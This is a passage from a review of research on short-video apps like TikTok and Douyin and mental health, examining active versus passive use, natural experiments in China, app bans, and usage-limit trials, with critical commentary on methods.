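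But Facebook users who were more active reported more negative emotions (0.17), and passive Twitter users made fewer unfavourable comparisons (−0.14). The team suggests that Twitter's readers felt lucky because it carried so much bad news.

Short video fits the theory even less well. Zhai, Su and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationships Between Short Video Usage and Subjective Well-Being*, point out that these apps connect people through similar content rather than existing relationships. A viewer who scrolls past a stranger's dance clip misses very little, unlike a Facebook user who scrolls past a friend's news and misses a chance to talk to that friend. Active use also means something different, because liking a clip that already has 200,000 likes will rarely start a conversation. The main effect of the like may be on what the recommender shows next.

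Viewers can envy strangers as well as friends. Ebster and colleagues describe interviews in which students in the United Kingdom said that "perfect-body" clips from the algorithm led them to compare themselves with the people on screen and to binge-watch. Other clips, such as one of a dog on a skateboard, are unlikely to make anyone envious. On a feed of strangers, the envy explanation therefore applies only to certain clips, and people who comment on those clips have seen them too.

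### Three meanings of "passive"

Researchers use "passive" to mean at least three things: the minutes a person spends watching, the share of clips they watch without interacting, and watching without attention or purpose. The same people can rank quite differently on each measure.

| Viewer | Minutes a day | Clips without interaction | How they watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 20 | 60 of 60 (100%) | Looks up guitar lessons, then stops |
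| Omar | 120 | 306 of 360 (85%) | Follows a few comedians closely and comments |
| Pia | 60 | 171 of 180 (95%) | Half-watches in front of the television |

Omar is the most passive by minutes, Nora by interaction and Pia by attention. If a study found that passive viewers were unhappier, its finding would apply to a different one of them depending on how it measured passivity.

The correlation between active and passive use scores suggests how people interpreted a questionnaire. The scores should rise together if people reported how much they did of each, because heavy users do more of both, but move in opposite directions if people reported each as a share of their total use. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies, most of them not about short video. For public posts, most correlations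 were between 0.30 and 0.55, which suggests that people reported amounts. Masciantonio and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39, so their respondents probably reported shares.

Of the meanings of "passive" use, watching without attention or purpose is closest to what critics of endless scroll describe, but surveys of active and passive use measure it least. The nearest evidence comes from research on "flow", a state of absorption in which people lose track of time. *Scrolling through adolescence* (Conte, Di Iorio and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of 633 Chinese adolescents by Qin and colleagues, in which problematic TikTok use was associated with concentration and a distorted sense of time, but not with enjoyment.

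That result fits poorly with the idea that inattentive viewing causes the harm, since the adolescents with more problems concentrated harder. People can pay close attention to clips they never meant to watch. Part of the link with time distortion may also come from overlap between the questions, because losing track of time in an app is close to losing control of its use.

### What surveys of short-video users found

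Only 121 of Masciantonio and colleagues' respondents had a TikTok account. These users rated how actively and how passively they used it on one seven-point question each, and neither rating was reliably linked to life satisfaction, positive emotions or negative emotions.

With 121 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, and correlations in this field are usually much smaller. The test of envy was even weaker because the survey covered only whether friends, family and colleagues seemed better off, so it would have missed envy of strangers in the feed.

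Conte and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of TikTok and adolescent mental health. Ten distinguished active from passive users, but four of those had only 5 to 12 participants. The review gives wellbeing results for both kinds of use from only one of the ten, a survey of 659 young people in China by Wu and colleagues. Those who spent more hours watching, which was the survey's measure of passive use, were less satisfied with their lives, while those who posted more videos were more satisfied. The effects were small.

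Wu and colleagues also asked what people watched. Viewers of entertainment and relaxation clips tended to be more satisfied, while viewers of clips about people and fashion tended to be less satisfied. A measure of passive use alone would have missed this difference, because both groups were watching.

In March 2023, Zhai and colleagues ran a larger survey of 1,086 people in China, whose average age was 21. Five questions measured active use, meaning how often people liked, saved, commented, shared and took part in live streams. Two measured passive use, meaning browsing videos and reading comments. The table gives standardised coefficients adjusted first for age, gender and daily viewing time, and then for social anxiety as well.

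| Outcome | Active use | Active, adjusted for social anxiety | Passive use | Passive, adjusted for social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Positive emotions | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Negative emotions | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

According to the paper's abstract, passive use did not predict life satisfaction or positive emotions, but this is true only after adjusting for social anxiety. Before the adjustment, both links were small but statistically significant.

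Zhai and colleagues interpret the adjustment as a mechanism in which people who only watch become more anxious about social situations (0.13), and anxious people are less satisfied with their lives (−0.36). Multiplying the two gives −0.05, about half of the total link between only watching and life satisfaction (−0.10).

The numbers would be the same if social anxiety came first. Shy people may prefer not to comment in public and may also be less happy for reasons unrelated to the feed. The −0.05 would then be a false link that the adjustment rightly removed, rather than a pathway from watching to unhappiness. Shyness seems at least as likely to keep people from commenting as silent watching is to make them shy.

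Two design choices may also have weakened the links with passive use. The highest frequency people could report for each activity was "several times a day", which many regular users would choose for browsing, so the question could hardly separate moderate viewers from heavy ones. The team also removed people who reported extremely long viewing times.

Zhai and colleagues then drew a network linking any two activities or feelings, including an activity and a feeling, that were still correlated after accounting for all the others. Taking part in live streams, by chatting or sending gifts, had the strongest links overall and was associated with less social anxiety and more life satisfaction.

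The team suggests that live streams might supplement therapy for social anxiety, but that is a large leap from correlations. A point's strength in the network is the total of all its lines, including those to liking and commenting, so it doesn't measure influence on wellbeing. If live interaction does help, that would fit the original theory, because a host who answers viewers in real time offers something close to the contact that Facebook users got from friends. However, it would be evidence about live streams rather than the feed.

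### A year with 590 students

*Longitudinal Associations of Active Versus Passive TikTok Use with Depression* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the hypothesis on short video. The researchers surveyed students at two universities in South China three times, six months apart, from April 2022 to April 2023. Of the 656 invited, 590 completed all three surveys.

At the start, the students rated three statements about active use of TikTok or Douyin, such as "I post short-form videos about my life publicly", and three about passive use, such as scrolling without commenting or reposting. They also answered seven questions about symptoms of depression, both then and a year later. The coefficients below are from a model predicting the later depression score, with age, gender and the variables in the other rows held constant.

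| Measured in April 2022 | Link with depression in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.43 |
| Passive use | 0.23 |
| Active use | −0.20 |
| Daily viewing time | −0.02 |

Among students who started out equally depressed, those who scored one standard deviation higher on passive use scored about 1.1 points higher on a 21-point depression scale a year later (0.23 × 4.76). Viewing time made no difference in these figures. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier longitudinal study that found a similar pattern for anxiety, although both active and passive users in that study later had a less clear sense of who they were.

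Adjusting for depression at the start rules out the simplest objection, that depressed students were already watching more passively, but not other differences between the students. The study contains an unusually good indication that such differences affected the result.

In October 2022, Li and colleagues measured autistic traits, such as not enjoying social occasions, which vary across the whole population. They proposed that passive viewing might strengthen these traits, but expected any effect to be modest because the traits are fairly stable. The coefficient linking passive viewing to the traits was 0.38, larger than the one for depression. Students who were less comfortable in company had probably always posted and commented less, since half a year of scrolling is unlikely to have changed their personalities that much. The team could not check this because, as it acknowledges, it measured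 the traits only once.

If the method produces a large "effect" on something that passive viewing probably barely changes, the smaller effect on depression could arise the same way. When Li and colleagues added autistic traits and self-esteem to the model, the coefficient for passive use fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. They interpret this as evidence of how passive viewing leads to depression. But, as with social anxiety, the same result would appear if reserved students with low self-esteem tended both to watch passively and to become depressed.

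The timing also complicates the findings, because the first two surveys took place under China's strict Covid-19 restrictions and the last after they had ended. Average depression scores fell from 9.5 to 8.4 over the year. Students with many friends had more to gain from the reopening than lonely students, and probably already had more reason to post videos.

The students' answers also don't match the behavior recorded in donated logs. On a scale from 1 ("almost never") to 7 ("almost always"), the average answer was 3.3 for the active statements and 3.9 for the passive ones, which would make posting and sharing nearly as common as silent scrolling. Students may have been comparing themselves with their classmates or describing the sort of person they are. If so, the scores could predict depression even if they don't measure much of what students did on the app.

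### The same distinction on other platforms

Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed 40 studies, 36 of which used their own measure of active or passive use. They counted how many of the 172 reported associations supported the hypothesis. An association counted if it was in the predicted direction and reached 0.10 in a single survey or 0.05 in a longitudinal one.

| Prediction | Wellbeing, such as life satisfaction | Ill-being, such as depression |
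|---|---|---|
| Active use goes with better outcomes | 22 of 56 (39%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Passive use goes with worse outcomes | 7 of 46 (15%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |

Of the 172 associations, 44 (26%) passed. This method tends to miss small effects, because a true correlation of 0.08 would fail most of the time. But none of the 36 associations between active use and ill-being passed, so Li and colleagues' finding that active students were less depressed is an exception.

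Their more serious objection is that the theory credits active use with benefits that come from reading replies, which is passive. Burke's original scheme had a separate category for receiving messages, which the active-passive split removed. Three of the reviewed studies counted likes or comments as active use, and three counted them as passive. This inconsistency also affects short-video studies, because likes make up much of the active use they measure.

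*Are active and passive social media use related to mental health* (Godard and Holtzman, 2024) reached a similar result with a larger set of studies, averaging the correlations instead of counting them. It combined 141 studies with about 145,000 people. Most correlations with mental health, wellbeing and social support were below 0.10. Active users had somewhat higher wellbeing (0.15) but also more symptoms of anxiety (0.12), the opposite of what Zhai and colleagues found for social anxiety. The only sizeable correlation was between active use and online support (0.34), which is nearly circular because people who talk to others online already have people to talk to.

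Passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes on social media in general, but not in groups. Godard reports in *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation* (2025) that the links in both directions fit the hypothesis better among adolescents than among adults. This would matter for TikTok, which has a young audience, if the links were causal.

The largest test among adolescents had discouraging results. Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each*, analysed yearly surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, who were 12 or 13 on average at the start. Pupils estimated their daily hours on apps such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, then divided that time by percentage between active uses, such as chatting and posting, and passive uses, such as browsing feeds.

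Like the American cohort study, this one compared each pupil with their own usual level. Pupils who generally used social media more had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, especially girls. But when a pupil used it more than usual, their symptoms were no higher a year later. For girls, the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.015 standard deviations per extra hour a day. Analysing active and passive use separately did not change the conclusion that social media use wasn't driving later symptoms.

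This design addresses the weakness in Li and colleagues' study, since a reserved temperament is a lasting difference between people. However, the questions covered all social media together, so 15 minutes of TikTok counted the same as 15 minutes of friends' photos. Like other yearly surveys, the study also relies on people's own estimates and misses short-lived effects.

Studies over shorter periods do find links between how people use social media and how they feel. Godard asked 495 young adults to fill in 21 short surveys over seven days. When people had been using social media passively, they felt less connected to others, both at the time and later, and people who felt less connected were in a worse mood. Active use was linked to feeling more connected. All of these links varied from person to person.

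Responses to passive use can vary widely between people. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens et al., 2020) looked at how adolescents felt after recently using social media passively. About 46% felt better, 44% felt much the same, and 10% felt worse. The proportions are rough, since the group had only 61 people and the 10% would be six teenagers. Still, improvement was over four times as common as decline, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that passive use harms people in general.

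### How much the distinction predicts on these apps

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for. Zhai and colleagues' coefficients of 0.13 and −0.10 therefore each correspond to less than 2% of the variation in life satisfaction between people. Most of the averages in Godard and Holtzman's synthesis correspond to less than 1%.

The result from Li and colleagues' study is far above this range. Depression at the start accounted for about 27% of the differences in depression a year later, and adding active and passive use raised the figure to about 37%. Short video could in fact be worse than other social media in this respect. But the study's results for autistic traits, the lockdown and the odd answers about posting are all reasons to expect a weaker link in the next sample. The null result from 121 TikTok users is too imprecise to support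 either view.

The distinction between passive and active use probably predicts wellbeing on short-video apps, but weakly, and mostly because people who comment and post differ from those who only watch. A teacher who learned that a student never comments on TikTok would know slightly more about how sociable the student is, but very little about how the app affects them. Someone who watches carpentry clips for half an hour without commenting would count as passive on almost any of these questionnaires, but there is no good evidence that they would feel better if they started commenting.

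## Mental health before and after short-video apps arrived

Surveys of active and passive viewers compare people who chose how to use an app. A natural experiment uses an outside event that exposes some people to more short video than others for reasons unrelated to their mood. In China, phone companies built fast 4G networks in some cities earlier than in others, presumably without considering residents' mood. If mental health later worsened more in the cities with early 4G, short video is a plausible cause. Such studies can cover a whole country for a decade, far longer than the four weeks of random assignment on Douyin. But because the event doesn't assign people at random, researchers have to argue that it was unrelated to mood.

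Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose towns with fast networks averaged 20 points on a depression questionnaire before short video arrived and 23 afterwards, while towns with slow networks went from 22 to 23. Depression rose by 3 points in the fast towns and 1 in the slow ones, so the estimated effect of short video is 2 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the apps, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If a big factory closed in the fast towns during those years, some of the 2 points may be due to the closure.

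An instrumental variable is something that changes how much short video people watch but affects their mood in no other way. Researchers estimate its link with mood and its link with viewing, then divide:

$$\text{effect of viewing} = \frac{\text{link between instrument and mood}}{\text{link between instrument and viewing}}$$

The result reflects only the viewing that the instrument caused, not viewing people took up because they were already unhappy. If the instrument also affects mood by another route, the result wrongly includes that effect in the harm from viewing.

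### Almost as bad as losing a job

*Flick, Click, and Sick* (2025), a working paper by Chen, Hou and colleagues, uses an instrument based on 4G coverage before 2016, each person's use of mobile internet before 2016, and the launch of Douyin in September 2016. People who had good coverage and already went online by phone could take up Douyin most easily. The team combined city-level data on short-video app use with a nationally representative survey that followed individuals from 2010 to 2022.

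More exposure to short video worsened mental health 80% as much as unemployment did. The harm was greater for the young, the old, the poor, rural residents and people without secondary education. It was greatest for "left-behind" older people in villages, whose grown-up children have typically moved away for work. Chen and colleagues trace the harm to envious comparison and a sense of inequality, lost sleep and exercise, declining health and abilities, and weaker family ties.

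The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the abstract does not state how much extra viewing it refers to. It would be more alarming if it were the effect of ten more minutes a day than if it were the gap between people who never watch and the heaviest viewers.

### Opposite answers from one survey

*Impacts of Algorithm-Powered Short Videos on Employment and Mental Health* (Liao and Huang, 2025), a Peking University working paper, uses data from the China Family Panel Studies, which has interviewed the same households every two years since 2010. The main sample has about 33,600 people. The 2020 and 2022 interviews included questions about whether people watched short videos and whether they did so every day.

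Liao and Huang compared the change in depression scores among people who watched any short videos with the change among those who didn't watch or hadn't started yet. The score came from eight questions about the past week, such as how often a person had felt lonely or slept badly. Watching short videos was associated with a rise of 0.096 standard deviations. The rise was 0.092 for daily viewers and 0.030 for occasional ones.

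People chose for themselves whether to watch short videos, so this comparison is not a natural experiment. Liao and Huang found no difference in mental health trends between future viewers and others before the viewers started watching. But the surveys were two years apart, so a bereavement between interviews could both lower someone's mood and lead them to start watching, and the earlier interview would not show it.

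They therefore also used an instrument, the number of agencies in other cities that manage video creators, weighted toward nearby cities. This gave an estimated rise in depression of 0.66 standard deviations, seven times the main estimate, with a confidence interval of about 0.05 to 1.3. The link between the instrument and viewing was only 0.123, and the method divides by that number, which multiplies any error by about eight. If the agencies tend to open near prosperous cities, anything else that changed mood in those regions would distort the result.

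The instrument's employment estimate is a good reason to distrust it. It implies that watching short videos raises a person's chance of having a job by 30 percentage points, which is hard to believe of an app most people open for entertainment. The main analysis gave 7.5 points, and the revised paper, *Algorithmic Job Creation*, gives about 3. Some gain is plausible because people sell goods and find work through the apps.

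Liao and Huang found that viewers slept about 5 minutes less a night and exercised about one fewer time every two weeks. They suggest that extra work left less time for both and that this harmed mental health, but phone use seems a likelier cause of the lost sleep and exercise. Among people with jobs, viewers worked about 41 minutes more a week, while daily viewers spent about 51 minutes more a day on their phones.

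Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Digital gratification*, used the same survey and found the opposite. They studied 5,053 people who had lived in the countryside throughout, and compared those who watched short videos almost every day with everyone else. Depression scores among the near-daily viewers fell by 0.053 standard deviations relative to the others, or about 0.4 points on a 20-question scale where changing one answer by one step moves the score by one point. Urban residents showed no change.

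The improvement appeared only in what Zhang and Zhu call the first year of exposure. Since the surveys are two years apart, this means the first survey in which a person reported watching daily. The later estimate comes only from people who had started by 2020, so it is less precise, and the benefit may have faded less than it seems. Zhang and Zhu suggest that short videos brought entertainment and information to places that had little of either. Daily viewers came to rate the internet as more important for entertainment and information, but not for work or socialising, and the benefit was larger in poorer provinces.

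The result could easily be due to chance. The published table marks the estimate of −0.053 as significant at the 5% level, but its standard error of 0.030 is too large for that. The table for urban residents has the same four standard errors, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Zhang and Zhu also randomly reshuffled who had started watching and when, and ran the analysis 500 times. The real estimate fell at the 5.6th percentile of those results, so about one shuffle in eighteen produced at least as large a benefit by chance.

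### Why the papers disagree

*Flick, Click, and Sick* describes its survey as a national panel from 2010 to 2022, which also fits the China Family Panel Studies. The three papers therefore probably reach different conclusions from data on many of the same people.

| | Chen and colleagues | Liao and Huang | Zhang and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | National | National | People who stayed in the countryside |
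| Exposure | City-level app use, predicted from earlier 4G and mobile internet use | Watches short videos at all | Watches almost every day |
| Mental health | Worse, by 80% of the effect of unemployment | Worse, by 0.096 SD | Better, by 0.053 SD |
| Rural residents | Harmed more than others | Harmed about as much as others | Better off at first |

Neither the definition of exposure nor the choice of survey years explains the gap between the results of the two papers with comparable methods. Liao and Huang's daily viewers did worse than their occasional ones, so Zhang and Zhu's stricter definition should have shown more harm. Zhang and Zhu left out the 2018 survey because it had no question about short videos, but when Liao and Huang also left it out, their estimate of harm rose to 0.114.

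Zhang and Zhu also adjusted for anything that affected a whole province in a given year, such as a Covid-19 outbreak, whereas Liao and Huang's main analysis adjusted only for nationwide changes. This could matter because people shut indoors by an outbreak would both feel worse and watch more videos. But Zhang and Zhu's simplest model, without that adjustment, showed a small improvement of 0.037.

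The choice of people is a more likely explanation. Liao and Huang defined rural people by their *hukou*, the official household registration, which often stays rural when someone moves to a city for work. Their rural group would therefore include migrant workers in factory dormitories, whom Zhang and Zhu excluded. Short videos might cheer up a farmer who has little else to do in the evening but keep a tired factory worker awake. Age may also play a part. Zhang and Zhu's daily viewers were 12 years younger on average than the others, and some of that difference remained after matching. If life in the countryside improved more for younger adults than for older ones after 2016, that improvement could look like a benefit of short video.

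None of this fully explains the disagreement. Both estimates are under a tenth of a standard deviation, so reasonable choices about the sample could change their sign.

The much larger effect in *Flick, Click, and Sick* comes from a different method, an instrument based on earlier mobile internet use, which is poorly suited to villages. According to Zhang and Zhu, only 32% of rural residents went online by phone in 2016, and the share among older people was presumably lower. The instrument therefore varies little among left-behind older people, for whom *Flick, Click, and Sick* reports the worst harm. The estimate for them may depend on the few who were already online, who were probably unusual in other ways.

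### What else a fast network brings

The 4G instrument's key assumption is that early coverage and earlier phone use affected mental health after 2016 only through short video. But the people who could most easily take up Douyin could also most easily take up mobile games, group chats, shopping apps and constant news. If late-night gaming made them miserable, the estimated harm from short video would include that effect.

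Comparing the same people before and after 2016 removes the effect of their existing online habits, but not of other apps that spread at the same time. The timing can help test whether short video was responsible, because Zhang and Zhu report that the platforms began targeting rural areas only in 2018. If villagers' mental health had already worsened in the 2018 survey, something other than short video would be the more likely cause. A decline that began in 2020 would fit short video better, but it would also fit the pandemic.

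When Liao and Huang adjusted for whether people used the internet at all, their estimate of the harm fell by about a third, from 0.096 to 0.061. This gives a rough idea of how much of the original estimate may reflect other internet use. The adjustment treats someone who checks the weather the same as someone who plays games for five hours. It could also remove part of the apps' real effect, since some people first went online to watch short videos. Zhang and Zhu adjusted separately for online games, shopping and learning, and their estimate barely changed, but they did not adjust for chat or news.

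Another approach is to compare people who install TikTok with people who install a different app. Maarouf, Greene and colleagues did this with 1,764 Americans in *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse*, using new Instagram or Facebook users as the comparison group. Both groups had phones and fast connections and were trying something new, so general effects of being online should largely cancel out. The study is about phone use, but the same comparison would be valuable for mood.

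Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan (2026), in *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, tracked nearly 7,000 American Android users before and after they adopted TikTok. Those who became heavy users increased their total screen time by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day, even though they spent less time on games and other social media. The rise was largest late at night, and these users went to bed later and slept somewhat less. People who barely used TikTok after installing it showed no change.

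These phone records, which don't rely on people's memories, support lost sleep as one way short video could harm mental health. But the heavy users are defined by what they did after installing the app, so something else, such as losing a job, could explain both the heavy use and the late nights.

### When an app disappears

A sudden ban should be a cleaner test, because it removes the app for happy and unhappy people alike. India banned TikTok on 29 June 2020, when the app had 200 million users there, according to TIME. In the United States, TikTok shut itself down for about 14 hours in January 2025, just before a ban was due to take effect.

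The evidence from India's TikTok ban and the American TikTok shutdown concerns where people spent their time instead, and much of it emerged in court. The US Federal Trade Commission had accused Meta of holding a monopoly, and Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The court sided with Meta in November 2025. *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the ban and the shutdown among the events that persuaded the court that people move substantial time between these apps. Judge James Boasberg wrote that during the shutdown the "greatest share of that newfound free time went to Facebook", as Tech Policy Press quotes the opinion.

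*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27, run in the days before the American ban. With real money at stake, participants stated how much they would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. They answered for three situations: TikTok stays, TikTok disappears for everyone, or only they have to leave it.

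| Other app | Net share valuing it more if they alone left TikTok | Net share valuing it more if TikTok were banned |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 points | 48.1 points |
| YouTube | 24.4 points | 41.8 points |
| Snapchat | About zero | 14.8 points |

The net share is the percentage of people who valued the app more if TikTok left than if it stayed, minus the percentage who valued it less. Other apps become more attractive when everyone leaves TikTok, because friends and creators move too. In a separate challenge, more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 minutes in some earlier studies where people quit alone. The challenge had no control group, so this difference is only suggestive.

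These moves would make a ban hard to use as a test of wellbeing. Someone who swaps TikTok for Reels or YouTube Shorts still has a short-video feed, so unchanged mood after a ban would not show that such feeds are harmless. A 14-hour shutdown is also too brief to affect anything but a person's mood that day. India's ban lasted, but it came during the pandemic and removed 58 other Chinese-owned apps on the same day, as Marketplace (2024) reports. A change in Indians' mental health that summer could have had many other causes.

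## Experiments that limit use or interrupt scrolling

Some experiments ask a randomly chosen group of volunteers to use an app less. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes a day each for three weeks. The limit reduced loneliness and, among students who started with high depression scores, symptoms of depression. It made no difference to most other measures.

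### Caps that most people exceeded

Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada tried to repeat that result in four experiments with more than 870 people, published in *Clinical Psychological Science* in 2026. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first three, which ran in late 2022 with 644 iPhone users under 30 in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants sent in weekly screenshots of their phones' screen-time reports, so the team didn't have to rely on their memories.

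After a week of normal use, some participants carried on as before for three weeks, while others were to limit their top three social apps to 30 minutes a day. The team also tested variations on this limit. Some people could interact only with those they knew offline. Others chose which three apps to limit based on how much they thought each affected their mental health, though they mostly picked the ones they already used most. Another group had a three-hour cap, close to participants' normal use, to test whether monitoring screen time alone would change how people felt.

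None of the versions improved wellbeing compared with normal use. Participants started at nearly three hours of social media a day, and those with caps cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, of the 346 people in the capped groups who sent in later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week, and fewer than 5% did so in two.

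In the fourth experiment, with 229 young adults, the team raised the cap to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of the capped group missed the target on all 21 days, and two people met it every day. The group's use did not fall enough to differ reliably from the control group's, and wellbeing did not differ either.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones partly because participants started with different levels of social media use. Dolan reports that students in the 2018 experiment and a 2021 follow-up averaged only about an hour a day. Under a 30-minute cap, those students had to halve their use, while Bradley and Howard's participants had to cut theirs by five-sixths.

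In *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, Dolan (2026) reports that a one-hour daily cap in another trial reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Howard thinks people who are distressed by social media, or who want to change their habits, may still benefit from gradual cuts and continued support.

### Being told to cut down and cutting down

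A trial that compares everyone who received a cap with everyone who didn't measures the effect of being told to cut down, called the intention-to-treat effect. If few people comply, the effect of actually cutting down can be many times larger.

In this invented trial, researchers tell 100 people to cut down their use and give another 100 no instructions. The figures are average scores on a wellbeing questionnaire.

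| | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to cut down, and did | 10 | 59 | 64 |
| Told to cut down, but didn't | 90 | 49 | 49 |
| **Everyone told to cut down** | **100** | **50** | **50.5** |
| **Everyone left alone** | **100** | **50** | **50** |

Cutting down raised wellbeing by 5 points, but telling people to cut down raised it by only half a point, because nine in ten ignored the instruction. Comparing the people who cut down to the group given no instruction overstates the benefit, at 14 points, because those who cut down were happier to begin with.

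A fairer method keeps everyone in the group they started in. It divides the effect of being told to cut down by the extra share of people who did so as a result, as in the bedtime reminder estimate. Here, that gives 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 points. This assumes the instruction had no effect on people who didn't comply. In the real experiments, many people cut back a little without reaching the cap, so dividing by the 10% who reached it would exaggerate the effect of cutting down.

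Low compliance also makes an effect very hard to detect. If scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 10, the trial needs about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and about 6,300 per group for a half-point effect. Bradley and Howard's experiments are therefore good evidence that telling young adults to use less social media doesn't help them much, but very weak evidence about the effect of actually using less.

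### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tested a restriction that relies less on willpower than a daily cap does. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, and gave them an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls, texts and computers still worked. A randomly chosen half used the block in the first two weeks, and the other half used it in the next two.

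The wellbeing measure combined life satisfaction with recent good and bad feelings. The mental health measure covered symptoms such as depression, anxiety and anger. In the attention test, people saw a stream of pictures and had to press a key for every city but not for the occasional mountain.

| Change over the first two weeks | Phone blocked | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Phone screen time per day | −153 min | −14 min |
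| Wellbeing (7-point scale) | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Mental health (7-point scale) | +0.64 | +0.04 |
| Attention (accuracy score) | +0.16 | −0.04 |

The waiting group improved by similar amounts when its turn came. When the first group got mobile internet back, its screen time rose but stayed 49 minutes below the starting level, and its wellbeing fell but stayed higher than at the start.

Some of the paper's headline comparisons look too favorable because its effect sizes, 0.45 for wellbeing and 0.56 for mental health, are measured against how much people's changes varied. Most other trials use the variation between people. By that measure, the first group gained about 0.27 standard deviations more than the waiting group in wellbeing and 0.39 more in mental health. These gains are still large compared with the 0.09 rise in wellbeing from four weeks without Facebook.

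Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of wellbeing, mental health and attention. But in the first two weeks, 47% of the waiting group improved on wellbeing, 52% on mental health and 46% on attention, without any intervention. If those changes were independent, about 86% of the waiting group would have improved on at least one measure. The real figure is probably lower, because wellbeing and mental health tend to move together, but chance would still produce a large majority.

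The bigger doubt is that participants' expectations may have influenced the results. They knew the study was about how smartphones affect wellbeing, and 83% were keen to use their phones less. Only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, or 38% of the 313 who completed all the surveys. Those 119 improved by 0.68 on mental health, in the paper's units. The average improvement among everyone who finished was 0.56, so those who didn't keep to the block must have improved by roughly 0.5, about 70% as much as those who did.

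Castelo and colleagues take this as a sign that using the phone somewhat less is enough, but people may equally have felt better because they expected to. The attention test partly guards against this, since participants can't raise their scores by answering more cheerfully, though they can try harder. Bradley and Howard's capped participants also knew what the researchers were hoping for and reported no improvement, but most of them were failing at the task, which was unlikely to encourage them.

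The two sets of results are compatible. Blocking cut screen time by about 139 minutes a day more than waiting did. If the benefit were proportional to the minutes cut, a 20-minute daily reduction would raise wellbeing by about 0.04 standard deviations, far too little for the cap experiments to detect.

The block also cut off email, news, maps and games on people's phones, and they reported spending more time with others in person, exercising and outdoors. The trial can't show how much of the benefit they would have got by deleting only TikTok.

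### A month of restrictions in British homes

The UK government commissioned the research company Savanta to test three social media restrictions with 13- to 17-year-olds in May 2026 and see how families would cope. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 309 teenagers and their parents before the trial and 307 after it. One group was limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, one had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., one deleted the apps, and one changed nothing. Parents enforced the rules through the phones' built-in controls.

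The report's main figures are for how well the families kept to the rules.

| Restriction | Kept to it fully | Mostly, with changes | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app per day | 32 of 75 (43%) | 28 (37%) | 15 (20%) |
| Curfew | 53 of 81 (65%) | 23 (28%) | 5 (6%) |
| Apps deleted | 51 of 73 (70%) | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) |

These rates are far higher than those among the young adults with caps, but families reported the rates themselves and could earn a £20 bonus for completing the trial. Savanta also placed people in the group they felt most comfortable with, and some then followed a different group's rules. The 70% therefore applies to teenagers who were willing to delete the apps, and a law that required everyone to delete them would meet more resistance.

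Teenagers under the curfew gave the clearest reports of better sleep, although many scrolled before 9 p.m. instead. Those who deleted the apps described better concentration and more family time, but lost the most contact with friends. The 15-minute cap caused the most arguments, partly because it could cut off a Snapchat conversation.

Savanta states that it did not design the study to establish cause and effect, and that the results may not apply to the wider population. The teenagers chose their groups and described their own sleep and mood, and there were no usage logs to check their accounts against. The month included a school holiday with good weather, which could have improved their mood. On 15 June the prime minister announced a social media ban, and 75 of the second interviews took place on that day or later. Teenagers who thought a ban was coming had a reason to stress the disadvantages.

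Savanta's restrictions also left a large gap for short video because they covered TikTok and Instagram but not YouTube. Teenagers with less social media time often moved to YouTube, games or Netflix, and some participants thought YouTube Shorts worked exactly like TikTok. A teenager could therefore have deleted TikTok and followed the rules while still watching a short-video feed all month.

Being the only one in a group of friends without Snapchat is also different from living under a rule that applies to everyone. A trial in Bradford should help show how limits work when friends share them. Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and give some of them an app that caps their daily use for six weeks, starting in autumn 2026. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *The IRL Trial*, lists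 anxiety as the main outcome and describes randomising pupils in clusters instead of one by one, so friends in the same cluster would have the same limits.

### Interruptions after 15 minutes

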